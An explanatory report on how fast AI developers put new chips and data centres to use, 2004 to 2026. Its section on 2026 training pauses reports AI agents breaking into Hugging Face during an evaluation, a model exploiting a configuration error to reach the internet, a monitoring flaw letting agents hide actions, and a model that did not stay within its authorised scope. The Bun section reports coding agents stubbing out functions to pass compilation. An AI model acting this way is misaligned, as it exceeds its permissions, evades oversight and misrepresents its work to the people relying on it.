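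Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a graphics card (GPU) to speed up a program that looked for text in images. Their network classified each pixel using the 11-by-11 window around it, which meant repeating the same calculation many times for each image. They combined these calculations into one large matrix multiplication. At the time, programmers could only give a GPU drawing instructions, so Oh and Jung stored both matrices as images and had the card paint a rectangle over the whole screen. The colour of each pixel was one number in the result. The card was about 20 times as fast as the computer's main processor. They found that the GPU spent 88% of its time preparing the data as images and only 6% on the multiplication.

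In 2005 Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, tried training a neural network on a GPU, a harder task than running one already trained. Training adds up many tiny changes to the weights, so it needs more precise numbers. On a card that calculated with 24-bit numbers, the trained network made about twice as many errors as one trained on an ordinary processor. A 32-bit Nvidia card matched the processor's accuracy and trained the largest network 3.3 times as fast as their basic program on the processor. But Intel's mathematical library made the processor 2.2 times as fast, so the GPU was only about 1.5 times as fast as well-written processor code. For the smallest network, the processor with Intel's library was faster than the GPU.

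Convolutional networks slide a small table of weights across an image. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) rearranged this step into a matrix multiplication. The change made training and use 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on an ordinary processor, and using a GPU raised this to 3.1 to 4.1 times. Most of the benefit came from reorganising the code, as with some of the programs later ported to Titan.

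With a 1.5x speed-up, a three-month port saves time only if the group has more than nine months of computing left at the old speed. Steinkraus and colleagues were thinking of the longer term, since the next graphics card would run the same code. The latest upgrade had doubled their program's speed. They wrote that special machines for machine learning had usually ended in "disaster" because they were expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. A good graphics card cost $200 to $500, and millions of people playing games paid for its development.

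### From CUDA to AlexNet

NVIDIA announced its CUDA programming tools on 8 November 2006 (NVIDIA, 2006). An early test version came with the GeForce 8800 card, according to TechSpot (2007), and anyone could download a trial version from February 2007. Version 1.0 followed in June. By December 2008, Jang, Park and Jung had published *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP* (2008), which presented a neural network written with CUDA. Jung had also worked on the 2004 program.

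The gains became much larger in 2009. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered network that learns from unlabelled examples. Published networks of this type had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and the researchers wanted to train one with 100 million. This would have taken several weeks on an ordinary processor, but it took about a day on a single GTX 280 gaming card.

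Because each update to the weights depended on the one before, the researchers could not simply divide the training examples among processors. Instead they split up the work within each update, assigning each example to a group of threads and each number to a single thread. They also had to limit data transfers. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the GPU, the calculation took 0.5% of the time and copying the numbers in and out took the rest. So they kept all the weights permanently in the GPU's memory and sent the training examples over in large batches. The fusion program GENE could not avoid transfers this way because most of its code still ran on the CPU.

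The speed-up depended heavily on the size of the matrices. Compared with a dual-core processor running a highly optimised library, the GPU was 12.9 times as fast on the smallest network and 72.6 times as fast on the largest, which had 45 million weights. With a million examples, the largest network took 29 minutes instead of 35 hours. Networks made of many small matrices ran only about 10 times as fast. For sparse coding, a different method, Raina and colleagues had to design a new algorithm to get a speed-up of 5 to 15 times.

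In 2012 a network now known as AlexNet, built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto, won the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little to train the whole network, so the researchers put half of its units on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. They wrote their own GPU code and made it public.

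| Work | Date | Time since CUDA 1.0 (June 2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, an early network in CUDA | December 2008 | 18 months |
| Raina and colleagues, up to 72 times faster | 2009 | about 2 years |
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 5 years |

Porting explains only part of the five years between CUDA's release in 2007 and AlexNet. The ImageNet contest began only in 2010, and until shortly before then most collections of labelled photographs had held tens of thousands of images. AlexNet used 1.2 million. It also relied on dropout, a new way of stopping a network from memorising its examples, and on a simple type of unit that made one test network learn six times as fast. Krizhevsky and colleagues would probably have had a much less impressive result in 2007, when the chips and CUDA were available but the images were not.

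### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the history of neural networks to argue that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even when other ideas are just as good. Researchers seldom influence chip design, because a new chip typically costs $30 to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. They test their ideas on the machines they have, so an idea that runs poorly on those machines looks like a bad one.

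According to Hooker, researchers had most of the components of deep neural networks by 1989 but did not widely accept the networks for another three decades. Ordinary processors handled instructions one after another and spent much of their time fetching data from memory, which made large matrix multiplications very slow. Engineers designed most special AI machines for programs that reasoned with logical rules, an approach that the main AI languages, Lisp and Prolog, also favoured. GPUs suited neural networks, although nobody had designed them for that purpose. Hooker points to a 2012 Google network that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, by Coates, Huval and colleagues, reported doing the same task with a small number of GPUs.

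Before choosing neural networks in 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues considered several methods that were serious competitors at the time, including support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour search. They rejected them because the methods accessed memory too often for a GPU. However, Raina and colleagues cite a GPU version of support vector machines from 2008.

The main weakness of Hooker's argument is that nobody can rerun history with different chips, and she concedes that the counterfactual is hard to model. In the 1990s, neural networks lacked large labelled data sets as well as fast hardware, so their late success does not show how much of the delay was due to the chips. Her modern example, capsule networks, has the same problem. These are a proposed improvement on convolutional networks, and they run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and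 TPUs. That made them slow to test, but it does not show that they would have outperformed convolutional networks on better-suited chips. If poor hardware can excuse any failed idea, the theory cannot distinguish good ideas held back by chips from bad ones.

A more modest and defensible claim is that hardware determines how easily researchers can try an idea, and so affects when they find out whether it works. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware, and advises them to write algorithms for new kinds of chip before these are widely available. Since AlexNet, chip makers have adapted to neural networks, and Google built its TPUs for them. This adaptation most helps the methods already in use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for Transformers, the networks behind most language models, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion,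 which refines a whole passage in repeated steps.

The hardware lottery also helps explain AI's short lag. Methods that ran badly on GPUs attracted less work, so the field now consists largely of methods that were easy to port. A physicist studying turbulence, by contrast, cannot switch to a different problem to suit the hardware.

### Why AI companies can use new chips quickly

Matrix multiplication suits a GPU because it uses each number many times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications on two million numbers, so each number takes part in a thousand of them. Each number is used more often in larger matrices, so the processor spends a smaller share of its time waiting for memory. Most of the other steps in a network apply a simple function to each number separately, so they also split easily among threads.

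Raina and colleagues measured a 72.6x speed-up from using a GPU. By Amdahl's law, the code they moved to the GPU must have accounted for at least 98.6% of the original running time. In the supernova program VERTEX, the code that moved accounted for 43% of the running time. The people adapting VERTEX would have had to port many different routines to approach 98.6%, whereas a neural network repeats a few routines in every layer.

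In 2004 Oh and Jung had to know how a graphics card draws triangles to run a neural network on one, and in 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues still wrote their own GPU code. Researchers today mostly use frameworks such as PyTorch, in which they can multiply matrices with one line of code and the framework calls the chip maker's library to do it. When Nvidia releases a new chip, its engineers rewrite the library, and thousands of research programs can run on the new chip with few changes. This depends on the quality of the chip maker's software, which may be why AMD's MI300X was less useful than its specifications suggested.

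Neural networks also tolerate the low precision at which chips are fastest. Scientists who port a simulation have to check whether small differences in the output are harmless. An AI developer can instead test the finished model, and if it scores as well as before, the rounding differences do not matter. The 24-bit card of 2005 failed that test, but developers have since learned to train with even fewer bits.

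An AI company also has few programs to port. If porting a program takes one person six months, a public centre with 300 programs needs 150 person-years of work. Even with its large budget, the Exascale Computing Project turned away most of the applications proposed to it. A company training a very large model may need far more than six months of work to get good speed from tens of thousands of new chips, but it does this once and can use the same code to train its next model.

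Finally, the company that buys the chips also decides what to run on them. It can assign engineers to the new chip while builders are still finishing the data centre, and it loses money every month the chips are underused. A public centre buys a machine for hundreds of research groups, and each group decides whether to port its programs. Unlike most buyers, Google also designs the TPUs it uses.

### How soon models appear on a new chip

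Epoch AI dates the release of Nvidia's A100 to 14 May 2020, and its count of models by chip shows the first notable model trained on the A100 appearing 11 months later, in about April 2021. It counts a chip as released once someone could buy it, rent it or use it for machine learning. A notable model is one that set a record, attracted over 1,000 citations or met a similar test. Epoch AI picks its frontier models, the ten largest by training compute at the time, from its notable models, so the first frontier model trained on the A100 cannot have appeared earlier.

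Porting the software took only part of those 11 months. Owners had to receive the chips and assemble them into machines, and then the developers had to train the model and publish it. If delivery and installation took four months, training two and publication two, three months were left for porting. The first-use lag, which starts when a machine enters service, would then be seven months.

A chip takes longer to come into ordinary use. The table combines the A100 date with the shares of installed performance that Pilz and colleagues found in large AI machines. The release years of the V100 and H100 come from *Accelerators*, a reference sheet from ML Hyperpolyglot.

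| Chip | Released | Milestone | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | first notable model, about April 2021 | 11 months |
| V100 | 2017 | over 90% of installed performance from 2019 | about 2 years or less |
| A100 | May 2020 | most common chip by 2023 | about 3 years or less |
| H100 | 2022 | over half of installed performance in July 2024 | about 2 years |

The last three rows show when companies had the chips but not how well they used them. They also contain little information about Google, because Pilz and colleagues' data include very few of its TPUs. Google released the TPU v3 in 2018, the v4 in 2021 and the v5e and v5p in 2023. By Epoch AI's count, developers had trained 44 notable models on the v3, compared with 68 on the V100 and 85 on the A100.

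### How long a chip stays at the frontier

Epoch AI has also measured how long developers keep using a chip for the largest models. For each of 14 chip designs, it counted the years from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The study covered 149 frontier models and excluded gaming cards such as those used for AlexNet.

To decide when frontier models had stopped using a chip, the researchers looked at the intervals between successive frontier models on the same chip. In 95% of cases the interval was seven months or less, so they treated a chip as finished if no frontier model had used it for seven months, and excluded chips used more recently.

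| Designs whose frontier use had ended | Number | Median lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |

A median of five values is not very precise, and leaving out the two of 14 designs still in use probably makes it too low. If both last longer than 3.9 years, the median for the newer designs will rise, though it cannot exceed 4.5. A chip may also be used again after seven months without a frontier model, as happened in one interval out of twenty. Using publication dates, which are often weeks or months after training ends, causes an error in the other direction.

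The study had chip data for 64 of 88 frontier models. It found that 15 of the other 24 could not affect the results, leaving nine that might. The figure of 149 also seems to include many models whose chips are unknown. Older designs were used to train an average of 2.1 frontier models each and newer ones 9.3, or about 80 models across all 14 designs.

The lifespans measure when frontier use of a chip ends, but not how quickly it began. If developers needed a year to produce the first frontier model on a chip with a 3.9-year lifespan, they would have used up about a quarter of its time at the frontier. Nvidia released the A100 three years after the V100, and the H100 two years after that, so the lifespans also imply that companies keep training frontier models on a chip after its successor arrives. Part of the delay in moving to a new chip is therefore a decision to get more use out of hardware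 the company already owns.

The reason frontier use ends after about four years is less clear. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown by about 2.3x a year since 2019. At that rate, older generations tend to fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction, and by then the largest groups will mostly consist of newer chips. Breakdowns matter less, because 69% of chips would still work after 3.9 years at the 9% annual failure rate that a SpaceDaily article reports from a study by Meta.

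The same article cites critics who put the realistic life of an AI chip at two or three years. They were concerned with the profits of companies that spread the cost of their chips over a longer period. Chips can still earn money when they are no longer among the most advanced. The blogger Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server. He also notes that Google has claimed to keep eight-year-old TPUs fully busy. Both companies rent out such chips, so they have a reason to stress how long the chips last.

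### Training runs and public supercomputers

AlexNet needed very little of the computing power that existed in 2012. The supercomputer Titan, which entered full service the following year, had 18,688 GPUs. If each had been as fast as one of the two cards that trained AlexNet, and the work had divided perfectly, Titan could have finished the training in about 50 seconds. With more money or access to hardware, the researchers could have trained much larger networks.

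The compute used to train notable models has grown by 4.4x a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The performance of the top machine on the TOP500 grew by about 1.45x a year over the long run, so the ratio of training compute to that machine's performance roughly tripled each year. Most of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from using more chips at once, though longer runs and faster chips also contributed.

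| Training run | Public machine | Time to repeat the run on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Titan | about 50 seconds |
| GPT-4, 2023 (over 10^25 FLOP) | Frontier | over 97 days |
| Grok 4, 2025 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) | El Capitan | about 9 years |

The last two rows divide each run's compute by the machine's Linpack speed, which understates how fast a public machine could train an AI model. At its mixed-precision speed of 16.7 exaflop/s, El Capitan would need 11 months to train Grok 4, which had the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026. Even the compute figures that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three, so the 11 months could be anything from four months to almost three years.

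## From new data centre to released AI model, 2024 to 2026

AI companies now take longer to build a data centre than to release a model trained in it once it is running. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, builders started clearing land in May 2024, and the first building was in full operation 16 months later, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. OpenAI released the first model it has said it trained there seven months after that. In those seven months, it had to get the chips running reliably and train and test the model. Companies publish few of the dates for these steps.

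### Building the data centre

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait for more compute at different levels of spending.

| What the developer has to do | Spending on compute | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
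| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

By these estimates, each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year. A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days. Developers who need tens of thousands usually buy them, and Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. For even larger orders, developers need new buildings and power supplies. An order worth $300 billion might require tens of millions of chips, but TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, made only one to two million H100s in 2024.

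Actual building times have depended heavily on the builder. xAI finished Colossus, in Memphis, in 122 days by converting a former Electrolux factory. It then opened the first part of Colossus 2, at an estimated cost of $9.1 billion, less than eight months after clearing land beside an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Amazon took about 16 months to build the first seven buildings of its Indiana site for Anthropic, which cost $15.1 billion (Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives the dates). Microsoft took 30 months at its Fairwater site near Atlanta, which cost $12.2 billion, and 33 months at the one in Wisconsin, which cost $14.0 billion.

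The table's estimate of two to three years for a very large data centre therefore fits Microsoft but is too long for Amazon. All these counts start from the beginning of site work. The construction time was longer, because it starts with the decision to build.

Schedules also slip during construction. Late in 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when several sites would pass 1 GW of total power. Epoch AI's later figures cover only the computing hardware, to which it usually adds 20% for cooling and other needs at Amazon's sites and 40% at most others. With those additions, New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026 instead of January, Colossus 2 by mid-June instead of February, and Abilene in about November instead of July. Fairwater Atlanta was forecast to pass 1 GW in March but had reached 0.9 GW at most by the summer.

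Other schedules moved earlier. In 2025 Epoch AI projected late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, a Meta site of more than 1.5 GW, but its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* now projects 2028. Chips also reached Abilene faster than first planned. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* describes an early plan to install 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, the generation after the H100, by the end of summer 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 50,000 GPUs were running there by late September, which is more than planned whether "GB200" means one GPU or a pair.

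### Getting the machine to run

A finished building still needs racks of chips, cooling and a network. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days from a completed roof to first operation, and longer if the cooling or power equipment is late. At Abilene, Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks in June 2025, about three months before the first building was fully operational. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in late March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that they entered service only in late May. In Wisconsin, the first Fairwater building looked complete in late January, and Microsoft says it became operational on 16 April.

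The chips then have to keep working together. At the 9% annual failure rate that Meta found for its own chips, a group of 100,000 loses about 25 a day. The software therefore has to save the training run's progress often and replace failed chips without losing much work. GB200 racks still had serious reliability problems in late 2025, after Abilene's first building had opened.

This stage also makes the start date of any lag uncertain. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, while others wait until the chips are online. Epoch AI has to infer many dates from satellite images.

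### Experiments and the training run

Developers test ideas on smaller models before they commit a large machine to a single training run. They seldom reveal how long this testing takes. They can do much of it on older machines while the new one is being built, so it delays the new machine's first model only if the experiments need the new hardware.

More is known about the length of the main training run. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute when published. Their training time grew about 1.4x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

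There is probably a limit to how long a run is worth continuing, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a model has to be finished by time T and training starts at time S. If the amount of useful training per dollar improves at a rate g, the result is proportional to

(T − S) × e^(gS)

A later start raises the second factor but leaves less time for training. The product is greatest when T − S = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows 1.35x a year and that better algorithms make training 3x as efficient each year. Multiplying these gives 4.05x a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40, and the best training length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

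The 90% interval for this limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times keep growing at 1.4x a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. On the same trend, a large run finishing in November 2026 would last a little over seven months.

Student researchers challenged the model in 2023, after comparing an earlier version of it with 95 past training runs. The longest run had lasted six months, which was consistent with most versions of the limit. But the average run used chips about two and a half years old, so developers did not seem to time their runs to get the best hardware. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips only every year or two, so waiting two months usually does not get a developer a better one. The formula also does not account for developers who buy chips and reuse them after the run.

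These objections weaken the model as an account of how developers decide, but they hardly change the limit, because most of the 4.05x comes from algorithms. If hardware did not improve, g would be the logarithm of 3, and the limit would rise only to 10.9 months. A more serious problem is that developers can sometimes adopt a better method partway through a run, which reduces the benefit of starting later. They also lose customers and attention while a rival's newer model is on sale, which could make them stop well before nine months. The limit is more useful as a rough ceiling than as a forecast of how long companies will train.

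When runs stop getting longer, developers will need more chips to keep increasing training compute at the same rate. They could also join several sites together. Microsoft is connecting its Fairwater data centres with a dedicated network so that they can train one model together. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes jobs taking weeks instead of several months. If that works, part of the gain from a new site could be a shorter wait for each model instead of a larger model.

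### Later training, tests and release

After the main run, the developer trains the model further, often through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. The developer also tests what the model can do and whether it behaves safely.

The wait between training GPT-4 and releasing it was about as long as a large training run is now. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022. OpenAI released it in March 2023. In the meantime, the company launched ChatGPT with an older model, partly to gain experience in running such a service before releasing GPT-4.

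OpenAI seems to have moved faster at Abilene. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that it trained GPT-5.5 there on GB200 systems. It released the model on 23 April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026), seven months after the first building was fully operational. On Epoch AI's trend, a large run ending that spring would have lasted about six months, leaving about a month for all other work before release. The run may therefore have been shorter than the trend suggests, or may have begun on other machines or on the first racks delivered.

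According to the reference page *GPT-6*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 March 2026 that the company was using the first Abilene site to train a model that he expected to be the world's best. He did not name the model. If he meant GPT-5.5, the rest of training and the final tests took less than six weeks. If he meant its successor, GPT-6 Astra, training was under way almost six months before release.

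### From opening to first model at seven sites

The table below gives the size of each machine in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Most of the dates and sizes are Epoch AI's estimates, including those from its publications *Colossus 1*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

| Site and main user | In service | Size then (H100-equivalents) | First released model known to be from there | Months between |
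|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, xAI | September 2024 | 100,000 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 5.5 |
| New Carlisle, Anthropic | June 2025 | 300,000 | none identified | unknown |
| Madison, Mississippi, Anthropic | June 2025 | 210,000 | none identified | unknown |
| Abilene, first building, OpenAI | September 2025 | 127,000 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 7 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, probably OpenAI and Microsoft | October 2025 | 388,000 | none identified | unknown |
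| Colossus 2, xAI | October 2025 | 278,000 | none identified | unknown |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, probably OpenAI and Microsoft | April 2026 | 446,000 | none identified | unknown |

Five of the seven sites have no entry because Epoch AI's records list their users but no models. Still, Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) reported that nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at one of these sites, New Carlisle, were all being used to train and run Anthropic's Claude models. Without knowing which versions of Claude were trained there, nobody outside the companies can calculate the lag.

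The two known intervals may also be unusually short. xAI and OpenAI had both promoted their sites heavily, and a company has more reason to name the machine behind a model when the model was released soon after the machine started running. Colossus had also doubled in size by the time xAI released Grok 3, so the model could have used chips that had been in service for much less than five and a half months.

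It is not certain that either model was made with most of its machine, as the definition of first use requires. OpenAI has not disclosed how many chips trained GPT-5.5, but Astra's case is clearer. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that its training used more than 100,000 GPUs at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. Abilene's first two buildings hold about that many and were operational by late December 2025. If Astra's training run occupied them, the first-use lag was a little over eight months, up to the model's release on 3 September 2026. By then the site had about twice as many chips, so Astra would be a borderline case if measured against the whole of Abilene.

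The curve method, which measures from when a machine of the same size first existed anywhere, gives a longer lag. Abilene's first two buildings provide about 255,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle had passed that by late June 2025, more than 14 months before OpenAI released Astra. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI had a smaller machine than Anthropic, not because it was slow to use it. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so even a record machine will be only about half the size of the largest when a model comes out seven months later.

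### Enough chips to serve every user

A company can train a model on a new chip before it has enough of those chips to run the model for all its customers. According to one forecast from late 2025, a new system takes six to nine months to go from first deliveries to public cloud access, and a company then needs another 12 to 18 months to get enough capacity to serve a large user base, for a total of 18 to 27 months. Until then, the company has to either design its main model for older chips or train one that it will struggle to offer widely.

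The choice of chip can limit the size of a model. Nvidia sells the GB200 in a rack called the GB200 NVL72, in which 72 GPUs share very fast links and about 14 terabytes of fast memory. A typical server with eight H100s has only 0.6 terabytes. A model with 3 trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 3 terabytes. It would fit easily in one GB200 rack, but would have to be spread over at least five H100 servers, which exchange data over slower links. Running it for millions of people on H100s would be slow and expensive.

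Nvidia had planned the GB200 rack for 2024, but useful amounts of cloud capacity became available only around spring 2025. Adding 12 to 18 months gives spring to autumn 2026. Late in 2025, OpenAI had far too few of these racks. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company needed 1.4 GW of capacity for inference in September, while the known GB200 sites at Abilene and Fairwater had about 0.5 GW. According to the forecast, GPT-5 must have been small enough for older chips, and larger main models would follow in 2026, possibly late in the year. The forecast also had Abilene reaching 1 GW by about the summer.

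The forecast for Abilene was several months too early. Half of the site was in service by late May 2026, and Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI's estimate for the last two is 1 November, based on how long earlier buildings took. The entry for that date in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* is generated automatically from the same data, so it does not confirm that the buildings opened.

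The main prediction did better. GPT-5.5 arrived in April 2026, near the start of the forecast period and about a year after cloud access began. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI trained and ran it on GB200 systems. But OpenAI had already used the new chips for an earlier model. Eassa writes in *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA* that GPT-5.2 was trained and deployed on a mixture of GB200 racks and chips of the H100's generation. A company can therefore get some benefit from a new chip well before it can serve everyone with it.

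OpenAI does not disclose the size of GPT-5.5 or Astra, and Brockman declined to discuss Astra's design, so it is unclear whether GB200 racks allowed the company to offer a larger model. Astra's first release to a limited set of organisations does not prove a shortage of chips, since OpenAI was also restricting access because of what the model could do in cyberattacks.

Future capacity should be easier to find. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that about 400,000 GPUs would come online after the 100,000 used for Astra, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. That is close to the number Epoch AI's figures imply for the whole of Abilene. The article describes the 100,000 as server racks, but Brockman's account makes clear that they were GPUs.

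The wait will start again with each new kind of rack. Nvidia plans one for the second half of 2027 with about ten times the fast memory of a GB200 rack. If that rack takes as long to spread as the forecast assumes, models that need it will reach ordinary users in 2029. A company using Google's TPUs might release comparable models earlier, because Google has its own large systems on a different schedule.

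### Chips without enough power

Some capacity sits unused because the electricity supply or cooling is not ready. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that power equipment at xAI's sites has lagged behind the chips, so the company has had to bring the chips into use in stages.

xAI's Colossus data centre gives a rough measure of the loss. By July 2025 it had chips equivalent to 276,000 H100s. That September, satellite images showed that xAI had removed some of the old cooling equipment, while a new substation still seemed to be unconnected. Epoch AI cut its estimate of usable capacity to 209,000 H100 equivalents and restored it in early November. If the estimates are right, about a quarter of the chips lacked adequate power or cooling for at least seven weeks, and the site lost the equivalent of about 12 days at full capacity. The images show the cooling equipment, not the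 chips, so the real loss could have been smaller.

A developer can avoid most of the construction time by renting computing capacity that its owner does not need, although this adds nothing to the world's total capacity. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus, more than 220,000 GPUs, and expected access within the month. The equipment had cost an estimated $12.9 billion. In Epoch AI's table of waiting times, a developer spending that much would wait two to three years.

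Anthropic still had to adapt its software, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Nvidia's GPUs need different low-level code. Companies do not publish how long such changes take. Anthropic also began using Colossus 2 in June, so it now shares that site with xAI and the programming company Cursor. A model trained there may therefore no longer be evidence of how quickly the site's owner can use its own machine.

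### The training pauses of 2026

From July 2026, safety problems held back research even where chips had power and working software. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it could let them do so more securely.

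In August OpenAI also paused RL training of the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that this pause lasted two weeks and that OpenAI's largest planned RL run remained on hold afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates that run's restart to 28 August. The delay was at least the ten days from the announcement on 18 August, but its full length is unknown because OpenAI has not said when the run would otherwise have begun.

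Anthropic had a similar interruption. It disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Its other training could continue, so the effect on its next release is hard to estimate.

OpenAI again paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools after a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to get limited access to the internet. It resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

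The two OpenAI pauses add up to 25 days, about an eighth of the time between the opening of Abilene's first building and GPT-5.5. The share of computing capacity lost was probably much smaller, because OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs in August and could use some of the chips to serve customers. Even if all of Abilene had been idle for 11 days, that would have been less than 1% of the roughly four years that a chip design is usually used for the largest models. Short pauses therefore harm a developer more by delaying it relative to its competitors than by wasting hardware.

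The new safeguards slow research for longer. OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference adds about 20% to the compute it needs, so a fixed number of chips can produce only about 83% as much inference as they could without monitoring. RL training needs a great deal of inference, because the model has to attempt each task many times. Moving work into more secure research environments also took engineers' time, and many Astra jobs were still waiting to be moved when OpenAI described the changes in August.

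Further interruptions are possible. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found new ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI then closed those routes. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

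A model can also fail its tests after it has been trained. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Faster construction or porting could not have prevented that delay. If such failures become common, a data centre's opening date will be a poorer guide to when the public gets a model trained there.

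## Whether AI coding agents shorten the rewriting of programs

Porting a large scientific program to a new kind of machine has often taken a team months or years. In 2026 several teams gave most of that work to AI coding agents and finished within weeks. A coding agent is an AI system that can edit a program's files, run the program and use the results to correct its mistakes. Agents write code far faster than people do, but people still have to confirm that the ported program gives valid results and wait for the machine.

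### Bun, a well-tested program

The largest of these ports came from outside science. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result looking good.

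Sumner ran about 50 workflows. In a typical one, an agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections. At the busiest times 64 agents worked at once. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After the agents had translated the rest, they had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. At one point they began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins to get the code to compile, and Sumner changed their instructions to stop this.

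Bun already had an unusually thorough set of tests, with over a million checks. Its developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the Rust version once it passed every test on all six types of system Bun supports, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

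The tests still missed 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one case, the agents had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

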